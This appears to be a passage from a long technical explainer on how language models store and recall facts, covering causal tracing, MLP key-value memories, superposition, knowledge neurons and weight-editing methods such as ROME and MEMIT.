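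The results for individual samples were noisy, but the trend over many samples was clear. The trend also persisted after further training. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of these models, and in all but six, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was at most about one in a hundred million. An independent Pythia model trained on similar text in a different order showed almost no correlation.

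These tiny probabilities show that the effect exists, but they don't measure its size, because with enough samples even a slight tendency to remember recent text better becomes unmistakable. The result does mean that ordinary documents leave detectable traces in the finished model despite the averaging in large batches. It doesn't show whether those traces are strong enough for the model to answer a question about any one document.

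A model's internal vectors can also carry information about the order in which it learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned on several datasets in turn, a simple linear measurement of these vectors showed how recently it had learned something. The signal persisted through long further training on shuffled data. It is not yet known whether pretraining from scratch also produces this signal.

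### When loss falls and recall collapses

Developers usually judge training by the loss, which can be a poor guide to factual knowledge. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training three released models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia articles. After each pass over the articles, they asked the models about 100 people and places. The loss fell with every pass, but recall went up and down. In an OLMo model with seven billion weights, the best method raised recall from about 41% to 49% after two passes, and further training reversed much of the gain.

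They then trained a Llama model with one billion weights for 100 passes over only the main articles about these people and places. Recall rose from about 30% to a peak of 37–38% between the third and fifth passes, then fell to 20–23%, below where it started. The loss, which had levelled off at a low value, showed no sign of this drop.

Learning the exact wording of 100 articles lowers the loss without necessarily making the facts usable, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with repeated biographies. The models had previously learned to follow instructions, and losing that ability may also explain some of the collapse. Their accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to below 30% within ten passes, and a model that has become worse at answering questions will score badly even on facts it still stores.

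The collapse is weak evidence about pretraining. Mousavi and colleagues used batches of only two sequences and trained a small set of added weights in the attention heads, leaving the MLP layers unchanged. They also repeated a narrow set of articles far more often than GPT-3's training repeated any source. The effect of frequency probably does carry over. The models learned more about people and places that were common in the original training text and little about rarer ones, although even these appeared in at least 1,000 documents.

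### Why comparisons of released models say little about batch size

Comparing released models by batch size doesn't reliably show how batch size affects knowledge of rare facts, because the models differ in other ways too. Gottesman and colleagues trained with batches of about 33,000 tokens, a hundredth of GPT-3's. On questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, their models reached 66% accuracy, compared with 67% for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights that was trained with batches about 64 times larger and on far more text. But their models trained only on Wikipedia, the source of the test questions, and made up to six passes over it. Either difference could hide a large effect of batch size in either direction.

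DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with very large batches, yet it had the highest quality score (0.847) of any model that Smith and colleagues tested. It was also the largest model in the comparison whose size is public, with 1.6 trillion weights, and nobody has trained a copy with smaller batches to compare it with. It scored only 0.43 on the rural dropout topic, but smaller models trained with smaller batches also did worse on rare topics.

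Comparing models within the Pythia or GPT-3 family doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because the Pythia models all used the same batch size and the GPT-3 models differed in several settings at once. Merrill and colleagues' OLMo runs come closer to a fair test. Kandpal and colleagues sorted factual questions by the number of relevant training documents, and testing the OLMo models in the same way would show whether the large-batch run lost rare facts in particular.

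## Where tracing finds facts being recalled inside the network

How often a fact appears in the training text helps predict whether a model can state it, but doesn't show where in the network the answer comes from. To find out, researchers follow a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" through the blocks, alter the intermediate results and check whether the model still continues with "basketball". They need open models for this, and have mostly used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia.

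In this prompt, "Michael Jordan" is the subject and "plays the sport of" is the relation. Each token position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the model can't combine the two halves of the name before it reaches "Jordan". It has to produce the answer at the last token, "of". Attention heads must therefore carry information about the player from "Jordan" to "of", because only they can move information between positions.

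### An MLP layer as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read each MLP layer as a collection of paired keys and values. Each of the layer's intermediate numbers (its neurons) has one column of weights leading in, the key k_i, and one leading out, the value v_i. If x is the vector that enters the layer at some position, then

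m_i = f(x · k_i)

output = Σ m_i · v_i

where f is the layer's nonlinear function, which in their model turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron becomes active when x resembles its key, and it then adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to m_i. By this reading, GPT-3 has about 4.7 million key-value pairs.

They tested the idea on a 16-block model trained on Wikipedia articles, sampling 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for what the pieces had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower blocks, the texts often shared their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper blocks, they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes.

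The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens, then checked whether the top-ranked token matched the one that followed the text that most activated the key. In the first ten blocks, it almost never did. From block 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

A typical piece of text activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked next token differed from the top-ranked token of every one of its values, so the answer usually came from a combination of neurons rather than a single stored entry. A later paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found these neurons nearly as interpretable as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split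 a model's internal vectors into many rarely active parts.

The formula also shows what one exposure does to the values. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at one position. The gradient for v_i is then m_i · g, so a sentence changes the value of every neuron it activates, which can mean hundreds or thousands per layer. For positions in two different sentences, with activations m and m′ and output gradients g and g′, the cross term in the first-order formula becomes

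(m · m′) × (g · g′)

Training on another sentence therefore affects the fact through these weights only if the sentence activates some of the same neurons and training on it would change their output in a related way. If the cosine similarity is 0.2 for the activations and 0.03 for the output changes, the gradients' overlap is their product, 0.006. This calculation covers a single layer, and real sentences have many positions whose cross terms add up.

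### Corrupting the subject and restoring one state

Causal tracing tests which internal vectors matter for recalling a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the model on each prompt under three conditions. They first ran it normally and saved every internal vector. In the second run, they added random noise to the subject's token vectors before the first block, which hid much of the information about whom or what the prompt concerned. The third run had the same noise, but at one position and one block they put back the saved vector from the normal run. They measured

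recovery = P(answer, with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer, with noise)

A large recovery means that the restored vector contained information that the later blocks could use to produce the answer.

Their main experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 blocks, already predicted correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a drop of about 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of this drop they could reverse.

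| Restored | Position | Average recovery (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector at block 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten blocks, centred on block 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten blocks | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten blocks, centred on block 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

Restoring one vector out of hundreds thus recovered nearly half of the probability lost to the noise. The appendix gives a lower average probability after restoration, 15.0%, which would be a recovery of only 6.5 points. The effect is large by either figure. Vectors near the end of the network were expected to matter, because the model computes its prediction from them. The new finding was the peak in the middle blocks at the subject's last token.

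Meng and colleagues then checked whether this peak depended on the MLP layers. They restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs at that position to their values from the noisy run. Restoring a vector from the lowest blocks now had little effect, but restoring one from a higher block worked about as well as before. When they held the attention outputs fixed instead, there was no such difference between low and high blocks. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to turn a representation of the subject's name into information about the subject.

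Tracing doesn't narrow recall down to one layer. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten at a time, about a fifth of the network. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers.

The location also varies between facts. When the model recalled the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" mattered more than the end of the name. The model seemed to infer where Madame de Montesson died mainly from the title "Madame". These cases show that a model can answer correctly from part of a name, without having stored anything about that particular person or product.

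GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, showed a similar pattern, though attention in the first few blocks mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. The pattern may not hold in GPT-3, which has a similar design but almost nine times as many weights as the largest of these models, and whose facts may differ from those in the test. The researchers selected facts that a model already stated correctly, so their averages may not describe facts it has only partly learned.

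*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important for factual recall in GPT-type models, but found that models based on Qwen concentrate factual associations more in attention.

### From the name to the answer in three stages

Causal tracing shows which vectors contain useful information. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how that information moves. Using about 1,200 prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they stopped the last position from attending to selected earlier positions over a range of neighbouring blocks.

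Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper blocks lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier blocks. The last position therefore picks up the relation first and information about the subject later.

By the time the model passes on this information, the vector at the subject's last token contains much more than the name. To estimate how much, Geva and colleagues used the model's final grid to convert the vector into a ranking of tokens, a technique called the logit lens. They measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose through the blocks to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor"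 and "Stark".

This measure is generous, because any word from the right paragraphs counts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The rise still shows that the blocks add information about the subject, since averaging the name's token vectors before the first block gave a share of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL.

Most of this enrichment came from MLP layers. Removing the outputs of ten early MLP layers at the subject's last token reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention. The enrichment happens before the model processes the relation, so it can't depend on whether the prompt is about Jordan's sport, birthplace or team.

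Attention heads then usually extract the answer. In 68.2% of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the predicted answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the subject's vector before an attention layer moved it to first place, so the heads weren't merely copying whatever was most prominent there.

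Some heads also seem to hold facts. For 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights directly linked a token of the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links involved 150 heads. The calculation approximates what a head does, because it uses the original token vectors instead of the enriched ones. But the result agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLP layers can still store facts, so it would be wrong to treat the MLP layers as the only place facts are stored.

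### Several weak contributions to one answer

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports that in the third stage, several parts of the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia each supported many possible answers, and the correct one received support from all of them. No single head had to work out both whom the prompt was about and what it asked for.

They could measure this because the residual stream is a sum and the final grid is linear, apart from a rescaling step, so each token's score splits into contributions from each head and MLP layer. The researchers also split each attention head's contribution according to the position it came from. They then sorted the heads by whether they drew on the subject, the relation or both.

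Subject heads extract attributes of the subject regardless of which attribute the prompt is about. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". After "plays the sport of", relation heads raise the scores of many sports by amounts that hardly depend on the athlete. Mixed heads use information from both the subject and relation positions. The MLP layers at the last position raise the scores of many sports, but don't raise the correct one more than the others.

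An invented example shows how these contributions combine. Each row shows how much one type of component adds to the scores of three tokens. The last column gives the probability of "basketball" if the model used that row alone and could choose only among these three tokens.

| Component | basketball | Chicago | tennis | Probability of "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 | 49% |
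| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 4 | 96% |

Probabilities grow exponentially with scores, so several weak contributions can add up to a confident answer. If the model also recalls rare facts by adding up weak contributions, training on the lighthouse sentence only has to make 1874 somewhat more likely than other years after "Port Arden", because the model has already learned from common text to predict a year there.

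Chughtai and colleagues note that this route runs only from the subject to the attribute, which helps explain the reversal curse. They used a small, handwritten set of facts and chose prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the separation may be less clean in a model of GPT-3's size.

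### An attempt to decode the lookup

A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda studied how the weights of the early MLP layers look up a name like "Michael Jordan". They used the same Pythia model and limited the study to one kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays. Their sample was about 1,500 athletes with two-token names who play baseball, basketball or American football.

The team removed everything the task didn't need. In the simplified circuit, attention heads in the first two blocks bring the first name to the surname's position, where the model adds it to the surname. Five MLP layers then process this sum, and a linear measurement of the resulting vector identifies the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

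The lookup can't simply add up evidence from the two names, as an example from Google DeepMind shows. Suppose a neuron gives each name a score s and becomes active when the sum exceeds a threshold. If it responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also respond to at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because

[s(Michael) + s(Jordan)] + [s(Tim) + s(Duncan)] = [s(Michael) + s(Duncan)] + [s(Tim) + s(Jordan)]

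The layers need a nonlinear step that responds to a combination of names more than to its parts.

In the simplest version of this idea, individual neurons would recognise a full name and add everything the model knew about that person in one step. To test it, the team calculated how much of a neuron's activity depended on the combination:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(another Jordan) − E(another Michael) + E(neither name)

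where E is the average activity. The excess is zero if the neuron merely adds the names and positive if it responds specially to the pair. For neurons that acted directly on the sport, the neuron's own nonlinear function accounted for only about 23% of the total excess, going by the median. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have begun combining the names.

The team also tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, replacing the activity of one neuron at a time with its average. If the same neurons supplied all the facts, the neurons that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the others. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between two years, 1984 for the NBA draft and 1992 for the Olympics.

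They next considered a two-step process, in which the first layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code and later layers look up that code. The first layers did break up the simple sum of first name and surname, which fits this idea. But pure scrambling should have hidden the sport until the later layers, and a linear measurement could already predict it partway through the supposed scrambling stage. The prediction also improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer.

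The researchers considered the ambitious part of the project mostly a failure, because they couldn't explain how particular weights connect Jordan to basketball. There may be no neat explanation to find. It's hard to predict an athlete's sport from their name, so a network that has learned 1,500 such pairs contains no general rule. The dataset was also small for the purpose, since the five MLP layers have about 50,000 neurons, which support far more facts than the sports of 1,500 people.

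### How facts can share neurons

A network could keep facts separate by giving each one its own neuron, but it would soon run out of neurons. With superposition, it stores each fact across many neurons that also store other facts. This works well because a model seldom needs two unrelated facts, such as Michael Jordan's sport and the date of the Port Arden lighthouse, at the same position in the text.

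A rough calculation shows how much sharing is possible. Suppose that a layer has 10,000 neurons and stores 50,000 facts, each using 100 neurons chosen at random. Each neuron then takes part in 500 facts, yet any two facts share only one neuron on average:

100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1

When the model recalls a fact, its 100 neurons all push the output towards the right answer, for a total signal of 100. They also add fragments of other answers. If the answers lie in random directions of a 2,560-dimensional space, a typical overlap between two of them is 1/√2,560, or about 0.02. The combined noise is then about

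√50,000 × √2 × 0.02 ≈ 6

where √2 is the typical number of neurons shared with another fact, allowing for chance variation. The correct answer stands out clearly despite all the sharing, and losing any one of its neurons would weaken the signal by only 1%. With one neuron per fact, the layer could hold only 10,000 facts, and losing a neuron would erase one of them completely.

The calculation assumes that the keys can activate exactly the right 100 neurons, a step Nanda's team couldn't decode. It also leaves out everything else the layer does. But it shows why a trained network is unlikely to have a separate neuron for each rare fact, and why researchers often see little change when they switch off one neuron at a time.

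### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Some researchers nevertheless look for individual neurons that matter for particular facts. Damai Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for those that contribute most to a correct answer. To score a neuron, they raise its activity gradually from zero to its usual level a and add up the effect on the answer:

score = a · ∫₀¹ F′(αa) dα

where F is the model's output for the correct answer as a function of that neuron's activity, and F′ is its slope. They keep neurons that score highly on several differently worded prompts for the same fact, which filters out those that respond only to a particular phrase.

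When only one neuron changes, the integral equals F(a) − F(0), so the score is the difference the neuron makes compared with switching it off. A high score shows that the neuron helps the model recall the fact, but not that the neuron stores the fact or has no other function.

The best argument for studying such neurons is that changing them has useful effects. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, used them to study multi-step reasoning. Models sometimes failed to recall the facts they needed and relied on shortcuts instead. Strengthening recall of those facts directly improved the models' reasoning.

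Nanda's team also found a single neuron that noticeably affected the model's predictions for baseball players. It was more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for an athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Holding it at its average activity raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, lowering the typical probability of the right sport from about 85% to 75%. But the neuron responded to hundreds of players, so it represented a category rather than a fact about one person. On Wikipedia text, it also responded to the word "External" in "External links".

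The evidence against single-fact neurons is stronger. In the key-value experiments, most outputs combined many neurons, and in GPT-2 XL, restoring even a whole MLP layer usually did almost nothing. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a teaching page from the research group of one of causal tracing's inventors, argues that many parameters and layers take part in a factual association. It cites experiments that changed a fact by editing weights outside the site that tracing had identified. Nobody has shown that models generally store a fact in one neuron or a small set reserved for it, though some neurons have an unusually large influence on certain facts.

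### Attribution graphs and familiar names

Features extracted from the combined activity of neurons may explain recall better than individual neurons do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such features to study Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew attribution graphs, in which each node is a feature and each link shows how strongly one feature contributes to another on a given prompt. Tracing these links from the prompt to the answer reveals intermediate steps that a before-and-after comparison would miss.

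In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that what a model learns in one language can help it answer in another, although it doesn't prove that a rare fact will transfer.

Haiku also has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and features that respond to known people, places or things suppress this circuit. Javier Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Intervening on these features changed the model's behaviour, but the researchers tested them only in English.

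Recognising a name and recalling a particular fact are therefore partly separate. A model may have seen "Port Arden" often enough to suppress its refusal but not have learned when the lighthouse opened, so it guesses a year. In the Pythia lookup study, the early MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes' names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames. The difference appeared even in a layer that the simplified sports circuit didn't need, so a signal that a name is familiar can exist separately from the fact a prompt asks for.

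### Recall in a finished model and learning during training

Tracing shows where information passes when a finished model recalls a fact, but it can't show which weights changed when the model learned it. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs b · a · x. In one training run, b is already 1 and the network learns the fact by changing a from 0 to 1. In another, a is already 1 and b changes from 0 to 1. Both runs produce the same finished network, so every trace gives the same result for both.

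The same ambiguity affects real models. Training on the lighthouse sentence might change an MLP layer so that it adds 1874 to the vector for "Port Arden". Or the layer might already add something distinctive for that name, and training might change an attention head so that it extracts 1874 from it. Restoring the vector at "Arden" would recover the answer either way. The model's predictions don't settle the matter either because, as Picozzi points out, the same predictions are compatible with internal vectors in many different coordinate systems.

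In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) present a tool that applies the logit lens to checkpoints saved throughout a model's training. In their main example, they gave the six-block Pythia model with 70 million weights the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but it did not rank first for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. It ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. Its probability was 3.0% at step 32,000 and 8.2% at the end of training.

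At the end of training, "Tokyo" ranked first only in the top two blocks. In the block below them the top word was "capital", and in the one below that it was "business". The logit lens can misread intermediate vectors, and it detects an answer only once it is in a form the final grid can use. An earlier block may hold the connection between Japan and Tokyo in another form, so this result doesn't show that the top blocks stored the fact.

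The temporary loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot the connection. "The" became more likely in the middle of training and may have overtaken "Tokyo". The example covers one prompt in a very small model, but it shows that a model that answers correctly at the end of training may have temporarily lost that answer along the way.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 facts through 40 checkpoints and the final version of an OLMo model with seven billion weights. The model was trained with batches of about 4.2 million tokens. At each checkpoint, they traced the answer back through the network and kept only the attention heads and MLP layers whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after 104 billion tokens, and on facts whose answer was a person's name after 293 billion.

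The number of attention heads involved in these prompts grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed to many kinds of tokens had a 95% chance of keeping that role from one checkpoint to the next. Heads that contributed only to the answer for a particular fact had a 48% chance of keeping theirs and a 29% chance of dropping out of use. The model can therefore keep answering correctly while the heads that help produce the answer change.

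Hakimi and colleagues report that, of all the heads that had this fact-specific role in either the last intermediate checkpoint or the final model, only about a fifth had it in both. Nearly 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean rapid turnover. The changes between neighbouring checkpoints, about 21 billion tokens apart, are better evidence of how quickly these roles shift.

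The MLP layers looked steadier. All 32 contributed to the answers throughout, and most kept a general role. But the researchers warn that their method makes this result more likely. They used a stricter threshold for MLP layers, and the thousands of neurons in each layer could change roles while the layer as a whole kept contributing. They lacked the computing resources to follow individual neurons, so they couldn't tell whether the neurons that first helped the model recall a fact were still doing so at the end of training.

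## What changing the weights shows about how facts are stored

Causal tracing leaves a model's weights unchanged. Researchers test more directly whether a particular grid of weights holds a fact by writing a false fact into it, or deleting parts of it, and checking what the model then gets right.

### Writing one fact into one grid

Meng and colleagues followed their tracing experiments with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that replaces one fact by changing one grid of weights. They treated this grid, W, the second of the two in an MLP layer, as a linear associative memory, which maps keys to values. A key k is the list of all the layer's neuron activities at the subject's last token, whereas in Geva and colleagues' account a key is one neuron's incoming weights. The value v is the vector that the layer should add to the residual stream in response to that key.

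Suppose that training has left W as the grid that best maps many keys k_i to their values v_i, so that it minimises the total squared error Σ |W k_i − v_i|². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W C = Σ v_i k_iᵀ, where C = Σ k_i k_iᵀ

C records how often and how strongly the keys use each direction. The edited grid has to minimise the same total error while returning exactly v_new for the key k_new. A vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, enforces this constraint and changes the condition to

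W_new C = Σ v_i k_iᵀ + Λ k_newᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C gives

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k_new)ᵀ

Λ = (v_new − W k_new) / (k_newᵀ C⁻¹ k_new)

The numerator is the difference between the output the edit needs and the weight matrix's current output. The change to the matrix is the outer product of two vectors, called a rank-one matrix.

To find k_new, Meng and colleagues ran the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random texts and averaged the neuron activities. They then searched for a v_new that made the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it continued "[subject] is a". They estimated C from Wikipedia text.

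An invented example in two dimensions shows what C does. Suppose the layer has stored the key (1, 0) nine times and the key (0, 1) once, and W returns each key unchanged. A new fact has the key (1, 1). W returns (1, 1) for this key, and the edit should make W return (1, 2) instead. C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so C⁻¹ k_new is (1/9, 1), the denominator is 10/9, and Λ is (0, 0.9). The edit therefore adds 0.1 and 0.9 to the second row of W. The last column below shows the result of making the same correction along k_new itself, which is the direction of a plain gradient step on this fact alone.

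| Key | Times stored | Output before | Output after ROME | Output after a change along the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.9) | (0, 1.5) |
| (1, 1) | new | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

When each key is counted as often as the layer stored it, ROME adds 0.9 to the total squared error and the plain change adds 2.5. ROME adds less because it changes the output for the common key less, though it changes the output for the rare key more. An edit could therefore do little damage on average and still spoil another rare fact with a similar key.

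### How well a single edit works

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which the model had assigned a low probability, such as "Pierre Curie's field was medicine." The table shows results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made to a fresh copy of the model. The first two columns of scores give the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. The last gives the share of cases in which it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

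| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Changing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME's edits still worked when the prompt was reworded and had little effect on neighbouring facts, while changing a few selected neurons hardly worked. In a separate test, the edited model was as accurate as before on randomly chosen unrelated facts. A middle MLP layer can therefore store an association between a subject and an answer in a form that the rest of the model can use.

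Each edit changes an association in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output when it is asked for Seattle's landmark. That requires a second edit. Edits also lead the model to generate made-up supporting details. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine.

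Comparing the probabilities of two answers is a lenient test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models write their answers freely and used another model to judge them. Across six editing methods on Llama 2 7B, single edits corrected the answers to 38.5% of questions the model had previously got wrong, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. ROME corrected 58.5%.

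The usual tests inflate scores mainly by feeding the model the correct answer's tokens as it generates and by cutting off its output at the correct length. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B continue until it stopped on its own, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something false, so the lower scores partly reflect models that had learned the new association but could no longer finish a sentence properly.

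### Consequences of an edited fact

A fact learned from ordinary text usually connects to others. If an edit changes the model's answer about who designed the Port Arden lighthouse, its answer about where the designer was born should change too. *SUIT* (2025) tests 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects on RippleEdits, a set of questions about such consequences. It compares its own method with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, and AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that should leave other knowledge unchanged.

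| Kind of question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical by-products of the edited fact | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Further facts about the new answer | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Questions that reach the edited fact from another subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even these scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the questions it used from RippleEdits, the answer already appeared in the edited statement, so a model could answer correctly by repeating it.

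Newer methods do better when they receive more than the bare fact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested questions that chain together two to four facts. Its method beat the best earlier one by a relative 6.3% on two-fact chains and 15.8% on four-fact chains. But all the methods compared received the other changed facts in each chain, so they didn't have to work out the consequences of a single edit. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on stories built around each new fact, which helped in every setting it tried. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied text makes facts usable. A rank-one edit inserts one link from a name to an answer, whereas training on many documents can also connect that link to others.

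### Many edits in a row

Successive edits to the same model soon interfere with each other. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits, models edited with ROME or MEMIT correctly answered no more than 0.2% of the edited questions. Three models edited with a simple fine-tuning method still answered 40.5% correctly on average, but they had lost most of their other knowledge.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, traced the failure to particular directions in the weights. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a grid into a sum of outer products:

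W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The vectors u_i are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors v_i, and σ_i gives the strength of each component. Researchers rebuilt the MLP grids in Llama 3 8B from only the strongest components, which made up 5% of the total strength, and the model kept about 63% of its performance on general language tasks. Adding noise to strong components severely damaged the model, while adding equally large noise to the weakest ones had little effect.

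Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in rounds of 100. General ability held up for about 1,000 edits but was almost gone by 2,000, when the strongest directions had turned nearly perpendicular to their original positions. To test whether this caused the collapse, they removed from each edit any part that involved a strong direction. MEMIT could then make 10,000 edits without the collapse, with 83% success on the standard benchmark zsRE. That benchmark's usual scoring may overstate the method's success, since average success on zsRE for single edits fell from 96% to 44% under Yang's stricter test. Even so, protecting the strong directions clearly prevented much of the damage.

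Other methods have also sustained long sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the most durable editors all rescale their gradients using running statistics, somewhat as Adam does, and that they collapse at once without this step. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and shows examples of edits that still work after 20,000 edits have been made. So the early failures show that a method can write each fact successfully and still damage weights that everything else depends on, but they don't prove that a model lacks room for more facts.

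### Tracing is a poor guide to where an edit works

Averaged over many facts, ROME worked best in the same middle layers where tracing had found the largest effects, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the match fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, then used ROME to overwrite it with a false answer at nine different layers. They scored each edit by

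score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer.

Tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work, even though edits should work best at the layer tracing picks out if that layer stores the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship.

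ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. Tracing did help identify the best token position to edit, which is the subject's last token.

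One interpretation is that tracing doesn't find where a model stores a fact, because the location it gives changes with the wording of the prompt even though the weights stay the same. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. *Moir* (2026), which still chooses its editing layers by tracing, reports that the peak in Qwen3-8B moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. This training seems unlikely to have moved thousands of facts up six layers.

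Hase and colleagues favour another interpretation, in which an edit overrides a fact stored elsewhere. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Overriding is plausible because the residual stream is a sum. If layers 12 to 16 together add 5 to the score for Paris, an edit at layer 6 can still make Rome score higher by adding 8 to its score, without removing anything about Paris.

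*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example of how a successful edit can mislead researchers about where a model stores information. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the ones that made its answers truthful, and changing them worked better than changing random heads. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible change to each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five could each match the effect of fine-tuning across the whole model. Although truthfulness isn't a single fact, the same reasoning applies to facts. If edits work in many places, success in one of them isn't evidence that the model had stored anything there.

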